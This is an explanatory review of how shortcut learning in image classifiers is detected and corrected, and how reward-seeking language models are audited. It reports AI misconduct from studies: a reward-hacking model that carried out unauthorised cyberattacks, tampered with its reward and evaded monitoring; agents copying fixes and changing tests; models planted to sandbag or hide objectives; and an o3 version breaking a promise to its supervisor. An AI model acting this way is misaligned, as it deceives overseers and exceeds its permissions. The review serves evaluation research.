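If detection misses a hack, the model may also misbehave outside the environment where it learned the hack. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a large model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

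The spread had limits. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

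Hacker-Opus seems to have learned to do whatever a grader rewards, so its behaviour depends on signs that a grader is present. The model that learned to write insecure code, by contrast, showed its misalignment in ordinary conversation. A developer who tested Hacker-Opus only in ordinary conversation could miss the problem, which is one reason to test for reward-seeking directly. The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment shows what a high rate of hacking can do but does not estimate what happens in a typical training run.

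Anthropic has reported a related failure outside the laboratory. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

Repairing the environment removes the reward for a hack, so developers do not have to train the model against a detector. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in early runs, coding agents retrieved finished fixes from a project's version history or copied the missing code from other folders. The team deleted those copies and the history that revealed the fixes, and protected the test files from changes. Wong and colleagues also consider monitoring no substitute for careful environment design. But developers can repair only the loopholes they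 have found, and finding them still requires a detector or a person reading what the model did.

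## Do the reported gains hold up when others test them?

Researchers testing their own methods reported most of the gains for image classifiers, usually using a validation set with many counterexamples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a harder comparison of five correction methods, designed to imitate fields such as medicine, where images are scarce and the validation set has the same skew as the training set.

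### A comparison with eight rare images per group

The comparison covers five tasks, each with one known spurious feature:

- *Squares:* tell whether a small square is dark or bright. The spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- *Smiles:* tell whether a celebrity is smiling. The spurious feature is the opacity of a watermark in the corner.
- *Blond hair:* tell whether a celebrity is blond. The spurious feature is gender.
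- *Tumours:* tell whether tissue under a microscope contains breast cancer. The spurious feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- *Follicles:* tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow. The spurious feature is its size.

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class, which leaves two rare groups. In the other, only one class has this skew, so there is one rare group. Each rare group has 8 training images and 2 validation images, but many more test images. The follicle images keep their natural skew, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

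On each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and applied every correction to that same network. Two of the corrections were last-layer retraining and Group DRO. The other three build on techniques for explaining a model's decisions:

- *Projection* (P-ClArC) is a form of erasure. It finds the concept direction for the spurious feature and sets the amount of that concept to the same value in every image.
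- The *sensitivity penalty* (RR-ClArC) adds the squared rate at which the output changes along that direction to the task loss, much like Fel and colleagues' gradient penalty.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) makes new training images. An image generator edits each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed.

Suppose a bird classifier relies on the background, and the generator turns the water behind a waterbird into grass. The classifier now labels the picture a landbird, but the teacher still labels it a waterbird. CFKD adds the picture to the training set as a waterbird on land, and discards edits that change the bird itself. It can therefore create counterexamples even when the original data are perfectly confounded.

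The table gives worst-group accuracy when the methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
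| Smiles, one rare group | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Tumours, two rare groups | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Tumours, one rare group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles, natural skew | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
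| Mean | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

CFKD has the highest mean, and it also came first on six of the nine datasets when Delzer and Bender averaged accuracy over the groups. But its outside help was of a different kind, from a teacher that would in practice be a human expert but here was a network trained on balanced data for the same task. Both researchers have co-written earlier papers on CFKD, so this is not an independent test of that method. They could not explain why it failed on the tumour images with one rare group, partly because judging the edited images takes expert knowledge of tissue.

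The set-up put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend fitting the new layer on images that were not used to train the network, but Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets this set had 32 images, and the network had already memorised nearly all of them, which left little error to correct. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, last-layer retraining performed best of all the methods. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since it normally trains a network from the start but was used here to correct a network that had already memorised most of its exceptions.

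### Finding the groups and choosing the settings

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task. In the smile task with two rare groups, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a strong watermark, but only 6 belonged there. On the five datasets with usable labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.6% for last-layer retraining, from 51.2% to 48.7% for Group DRO, from 52.0% to 41.1% for projection, and from 57.8% to 48.4% for the penalty.

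Even these labels came mostly from clusters that the researchers outlined by hand on a plot of the heatmaps' similarities, because standard clustering algorithms almost never separated the groups. They also tried many settings and knew which feature they were looking for. A developer who did not know the shortcut might have stopped at the wrong clusters.

The second obstacle was choosing between settings when a rare group had only two validation images. A corrected model that classifies about half of that group correctly will get both images right a quarter of the time, so if a developer tries 20 such models, about five will score 100% on the group. A better model that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of the two images in 19% of cases and score 50% or less. The more settings a method has, the more chances there are to pick a model that scored well by luck. This affected projection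 and the penalty most, because both needed large searches.

On the squares with two rare groups, SpRAy's labels differed from the true ones for only about 3 images in 1,000. Yet the penalty's worst-group accuracy was 75.2% with SpRAy's labels and 53.6% with the true ones. If chance can produce a gap of more than 20 points between nearly identical sets of labels, many of the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

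### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Many methods that find counterexamples without group labels still use group labels to choose their settings. Just Train Twice, for example, needs a stopping epoch for its first run and a weight for the examples misclassified in that run. Liu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for Just Train Twice, which they developed, and for Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that an auxiliary model gets wrong, and CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the examples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy and by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

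| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | Portraits, by worst group | Portraits, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without the group labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on the portraits. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Liu and colleagues had also used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training.

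They acknowledge that the methods still need these labels, but point out that a small labelled set can be enough. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 images, a tenth of the validation set, of which perhaps a dozen show waterbirds on land. With half as many images, its score fell to 76.0%. Delzer and Bender had only two images per rare group, well below the number in either test.

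Researchers have since become more open about this reliance on group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists *Just Train Twice* and EIIL among methods supervised by validation groups, and *NeuronTune* (2025) calls methods semi-supervised if they need some group labels in a held-out set to perform at their best. Kumar makes the same criticism of methods that rely on early training.

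Researchers can also choose settings by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires only class labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this surprisingly effective. It suits Waterbirds, where half the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, so a model that relies on the background does badly on that class. It would not help with a skewed validation set like the 1,000 images in the earlier example. In that set, a model that relies on the background is right on about 95% of each class and a model that relies on the bird on about 90%, so worst-class accuracy would favour the model that relies on the background.

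### Do repeats and benchmarks agree?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for making models work in new environments. They found that ordinary training could be surprisingly robust if researchers tuned it well enough, according to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024).

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, found something similar on Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 65.7% to 80.1%, depending on whether they used data augmentation and early stopping. They also repeated the published experiments with their own code, using both a pretrained network and one that started from random weights.

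| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Published | Repeat, pretrained | Repeat, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best of three set-ups | – | 80.1% | 23.5% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| SPARE | 89.8% | 91.6% | 50.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 90.6% | 50.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 85.7% | 50.7% |

With a pretrained network, the published results mostly hold up, though Just Train Twice and EIIL beat the best version of ordinary training by only about 3 points. Last-layer retraining and SPARE still beat it by more than 10 points. Two of SPARE's developers also worked on this comparison. Without pretraining, no method in the table did much better on its worst group than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Much of the success on Waterbirds therefore depends on a network that had already learned useful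 features from other photographs. All the methods in this comparison also had a group-labelled validation set for tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They separated spurious correlations from rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes missing from the training data. The algorithms improved accuracy on the worst group for only some of these problems. Raising worst-group accuracy could also reduce the lowest precision for any class, meaning that a larger share of the model's predictions of that class were wrong.

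Bell and colleagues used the published results from that project to check whether benchmarks rank methods in the same order. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on the celebrity portraits, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in different contexts. Last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

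Part of the explanation is that NICO++ tests something else. Yang and colleagues list it under all three of the other problems but not under spurious correlations. To compare benchmarks more fairly, Bell and colleagues measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(labels of the worst test group | reweighted model) ÷ P(the same labels | ordinary model)]

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight during training. If the spurious correlation is the main difficulty, this model should predict the worst group's labels much better than the ordinary model does, which would make K large. K was 2.39 for the portraits, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The Waterbirds value stayed at 1.32 when the team replaced the birds' backgrounds with cities and countryside.

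Bell and colleagues recommend computing K for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best or tied-best result on five of eight test datasets. The gains were often small, such as 86.7% instead of 84.8% on Waterbirds, and on MetaShift the method chosen this way scored 72.3%, while one chosen another way scored 80.0%. Computing K requires group labels, so it cannot help a developer who does not yet know the shortcut. Simple reweighting, equal sampling and Group DRO were among the few methods that did well across most benchmarks, and all three use group labels in training.

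### When there is more than one shortcut

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. This happens in the earlier two-number example if we add a third number, which is 2 if there is a boat beside the bird and −2 if there is a tree. In training, every waterbird is on water beside a boat, so its numbers are 1 for the bird, 2 for the background and 2 for the object. Every landbird has the opposite numbers. If the weights start at zero, ordinary training brings them to 0.11, 0.22 and 0.22. If developers penalise reliance on the background, the weights become 0.2, 0 and 0.4.

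| Test picture | Score, ordinary training | Score, background penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land, beside a boat | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Waterbird on water, beside a tree | 0.11 | −0.6 |
| Waterbird on land, beside a tree | −0.78 | −0.6 |

The model labels an image "waterbird" when its score is positive. Developers who tested the model only on unusual backgrounds would see a large improvement, but it now misclassifies waterbirds beside trees that it used to classify correctly.

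The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) credits Li and others with showing that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, and lists interactions between shortcuts as an open problem. Just Train Twice showed a similar trade-off on UrbanCars, where a longer first run made the final model less sensitive to unusual objects but more sensitive to unusual backgrounds. Sebra and SPARE handled the two shortcuts better, but their developers ran those tests themselves and used group labels to tune or check the methods.

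Joshi and colleagues built a more realistic test, SpuCoAnimals, from ImageNet photographs of four animal classes with two spurious correlations. They report that existing methods were not very effective at finding the groups or correcting the model. On a separate dataset of synthetic digits, methods that infer groups performed poorly on subtler correlations, and even a small share of wrong labels could disrupt methods that optimise for the worst-performing group.

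Delzer and Bender planted or selected one spurious feature per dataset, but the datasets contained others. By chance, the few tumour images with a black bar across them were all in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for these extra features, so they could not check whether correcting for gender or colour cast had made the networks rely on them more. CFKD might handle extra features better because it edits each image several times, changing a different feature each time, but they did not test it on data with several known shortcuts.

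## What evidence would show that the approach works?

The claim that automatic detection can make models robust combines several smaller claims, and a method can meet one but not another. For example, ShortcutProbe's retraining helped on chest X-rays even when it used random directions, so the improvement doesn't show that detection worked. Each claim therefore needs its own test with a control, and researchers should agree in advance on what result would refute it.

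| Claim | Test | Control | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds shortcuts nobody told it about | Count the planted shortcuts it names | Models with no planted shortcut | It misses more than an agreed share, or flags clean models about as often |
| The intervention lowers reliance on them | Change one feature at a time and measure the change in output | Ordinary training, and the same intervention on random directions | Random directions work as well, or reliance moves to another shortcut |
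| The intended ability survives | Measure accuracy in every group, and change the intended feature to see whether the output follows | Training on balanced data | Accuracy falls short by more than an agreed margin |
| The result lasts | Test on new sources of data, then train further without the intervention | The balanced model, with the same further training | Reliance returns more strongly than in the control |
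| The result holds at larger scale | Repeat the trial on larger models with the same rules | Ordinary training at each size | The benefit disappears as models grow |

The second claim is weak evidence without the third, because a model that gives the same answer to every picture also relies on no spurious feature. The control for the fourth claim matters because enough further training on skewed data can bring a shortcut back, even in a model that first learned from balanced data.

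*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes close to testing the last two claims. In this study, AI systems devised training methods and data to reduce 10 known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks could already measure these failures, so the study does not test whether a detector can find an unknown one.

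### A blind trial

Three teams could test the first three claims together. The planting team prepares 20 sets of bird photographs, each photograph labelled as a waterbird or a landbird. It plants two shortcuts in each of 15 sets and none in the other five. The shortcuts should vary, and could include a tag in the corner, a blur, a colour cast, a background or an object beside the bird. Some should match the label in every picture and others in 95% of pictures. The team leaves natural correlations in place and adds harmless decoys, such as a watermark that appears equally often on both kinds of bird.

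The detection team gets the pictures, their class labels and a description of the task. It gets no group labels, and its validation pictures have the same skew as its training pictures, so it cannot tune its method on hidden labels. It may use pretrained models but must list all the outside information it used. By a fixed deadline, it submits one corrected model for each set and names up to five suspected features. The limit prevents the team from catching every shortcut by listing every feature it can think of.

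The scoring team holds the list of planted shortcuts and edits the test pictures one feature at a time. For example, it adds the tag to one copy of a picture and, as a control, pastes a plain patch of the same size onto another. It also tests the shortcuts that the detection team missed, because the model may now rely on them more. If the detection team names a natural feature, the scoring team edits that too and asks bird experts whether it belongs to the bird. It does the same for the five clean sets, where a flagged feature may be a real shortcut that nobody planted. Cardozo and colleagues evaluate explanation methods in a similar way, by comparing models trained with and without a spurious signal.

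The scoring team compares each corrected model with three others:

- *Ordinary training* shows how much the model relied on each feature before the correction.
- *The same intervention on random directions* shows how much of the gain comes from restricting the model in any way at all. For a method that reweights examples, the equivalent is to reweight a random set of the same size.
- *Training on balanced data* shows how much there was to gain. The data are balanced only for the planted features, so a good method could beat this model by also correcting a natural shortcut.

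If the detection team used extra labelled pictures, those pictures may account for the improvement, so the scoring team should also fit a new last layer using only them.

Fel and colleagues used a graded version of the random-direction control on Waterbirds with a frozen encoder. They rotated the penalised direction away from the background direction in steps, with 10 random variations at each step. Accuracy fell as the angle grew, which is better evidence that the direction matters than a single comparison with a random direction.

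### How many cases are enough?

With 25 test cases in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 36% to 76%. This applies to Fel and colleagues' chest X-ray result, where balanced training scored 56.0% on the worst group and ordinary training 33.3%. If the two scores came from separate patients, the difference of 22.7 points would have a standard error of about 14 points. Both models saw the same patients, which should reduce the error, but only a patient-by-patient comparison would show by how much. Averaging over three training runs does not remove it, because every run faces the same patients. Penalties that scored a few points above 56.0% may therefore be no better than balanced training.

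Taking the worst score among several small groups also biases the result downwards. A model whose true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups, with 25 test cases per group, will on average score about 60% on its worst group. The bias is smaller when the model is clearly less accurate on one group than on the others. Small test sets can therefore make a successful correction look weaker than it is.

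Many of the gaps between methods are only a few points, such as the 5 points between guessed and true groups in Kumar's blur test. Suppose researchers want to tell a true accuracy of 80% from one of 86%, with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they test the models on separate cases, each model needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.06² ≈ 610 cases

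from the worst group alone. Using the same cases for both models can reduce this number. If the models disagree on only 10% of cases, about 220 are enough, and if they disagree on 20%, about 430.

Researchers need to train each method several times because adding test cases does not reduce the variation between training runs. If scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 6-point difference between two methods requires about a dozen runs of each, even with an unlimited test set.

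The sample size for evaluating a detector is the number of shortcuts it is tested on. A detector that misses a share m of all shortcuts catches 30 out of 30 with probability (1 − m)³⁰, which is 5% when m is 9.5%. A perfect score on 30 shortcuts is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence.

| Planted shortcuts | Missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
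|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

These limits assume that each shortcut is a separate test. If the 30 shortcuts were ten variants each of a tag, a blur and a colour cast, and the detector always caught all or none of each kind, there would be only three separate tests and the limit would be 63%.

### Blind audits of planted behaviours

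Several groups have run the detection part of such a trial on language models. They plant a behaviour instead of a spurious feature, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Anthropic ran one of these *auditing games* in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

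An auditing game is informative only if the model has the planted behaviour. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked this in a copy of the Anthropic model. They trained it on documents describing about 50 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films, then trained it to exploit all but five of them. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective. Two prompting techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model's objective almost never worked on the copy. The team also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but they did not run a new game, so they could not tell whether the feature would have helped auditors.

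*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, has the design closest to the blind trial. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three harmless decoys, some with distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team had to tell them apart, and a referee applied rules set in advance. To win, the second team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every decoy, and support each accusation with understandable evidence.

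The rules also required proof that the sandbaggers were hiding an ability. Their scores had to rise by at least 10 points on at least one test when the prompt included a secret password. The decoys could not score more than 5 points below the model they came from.

After 160 hours of work, the detection team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. In a second phase, when the team could train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full ability, but sometimes also improved the decoys. An intervention can therefore work even when detection fails, which is another reason to test the two separately. Taylor and colleagues say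 they cannot estimate a detection rate from one detection team and ten models, including those from a practice game.

Larger samples are hard to get with people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more often than the original model did. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

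The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations did less well overall. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but in one case they raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents about the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training against confessing. A planting team that uses only one technique could therefore make a detector look much better than it is. AuditBench also has no clean models and allows ten guesses, so its success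 rates don't account for false alarms.

Auditors have done better when the model hides nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that it is unclear how success in these games carries over to real models. The games could be easier or harder than auditing real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces that may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that came to do so by accident.

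### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The second claim requires an edit that changes one feature at a time. For a language model, the relevant feature may be its belief about what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The two motives are perfectly confounded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them in three steps:

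1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, which state that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer another. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
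3. Give both copies the same tasks and calculate

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions if users prefer them)

The gap is near zero if the model ignores both preferences and positive if it follows the grader's. The documents describe only what each party wants, so they contain no examples of model behaviour to copy.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model may assume that different authorities agree. In early experiments, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Putting the beliefs in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may then recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

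In the first of two validation tests, the team trained three models, each to please a different known authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and had learned the user-pleasing role least well. This explanation is plausible, but the team offered it after seeing the result, so the test was only a partial success.

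The second validation was closer to a blind test, because the team had not trained the models. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by changing the tests. The average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points in the original version of the first model to 86 in the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for the second model. Redwood had also judged that the first model learned reward hacking more thoroughly.

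Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. An early version broke the promise in 40% of attempts if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. With about 300 attempts per figure, the change is too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from a single training run. In the coding-style tests, the gap also grew for pairs of authorities that included the grader, but changed comparatively little for other pairs. This makes it less likely that late versions simply respond more to any belief.

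Developers could run the same measurement before and after an intervention. The team also suggests that a sudden rise in the grader gap could indicate reward hacking during training, but has not tested this. A low gap would be hard to interpret in a new model, because the team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Models also sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task.

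### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

A blind trial measures how well a detector finds the kinds of shortcuts that the planting team could imagine, so the 10% limit on the miss rate applies only to those kinds. If a natural shortcut is on neither the planted list nor the detection team's list, nobody will edit it, and the corrected model can pass every test while still relying on it.

Two detection teams working separately could give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts they both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 natural shortcuts, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's shortcuts. If it also found half of all the shortcuts, its 10 are half of a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they both missed about 4. But this estimate assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If both use heatmaps, which did badly on blur in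 Adebayo and colleagues' tests, they will tend to miss the same shortcuts, and the true number will be higher.

### What would count as reliable?

For a medical classifier, developers can make the claim narrow enough to test, because the task is fixed, the hospitals are known, and doctors can list many of the likely shortcuts, such as chest drains, electrode leads, scanner types and printed text. A reasonable standard for a model that detects collapsed lungs would be that, at every hospital that uses it, the model finds a minimum share of the cases without a chest drain and does nearly as well on those cases as on cases with a drain. Doctors would have to set the minimum share and the acceptable difference, because both depend on how harmful a missed case is.

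The test requires many patients but is feasible. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. If 80% of its collapsed-lung images show a drain, as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, it has to collect about 700 cases to find 140 without one. It would need to repeat the test after any retraining or change of scanner, and to keep checking the model's errors for shortcuts that nobody listed.

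A general agent has no such list, because its tasks and possible actions are open-ended. Developers can still set a limit for one kind of failure in one kind of work. For example, they could require that a coding agent tamper with tests in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. They could claim with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit if they found no tampering in about 30,000 tasks drawn at random from real use. At a rate just under the limit, an agent that does a million tasks a day would still tamper with tests in almost 100 of them.

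The calculation also assumes that the developers would notice every failure and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, so an absence of failures under obvious supervision would be weak evidence about unsupervised work. A reasonable standard for an agent would therefore cover only named tasks and permissions. It would also require the failure rate to stay below the limit both when the agent believes that the grader rewards the failure and when it believes that nobody is grading it.
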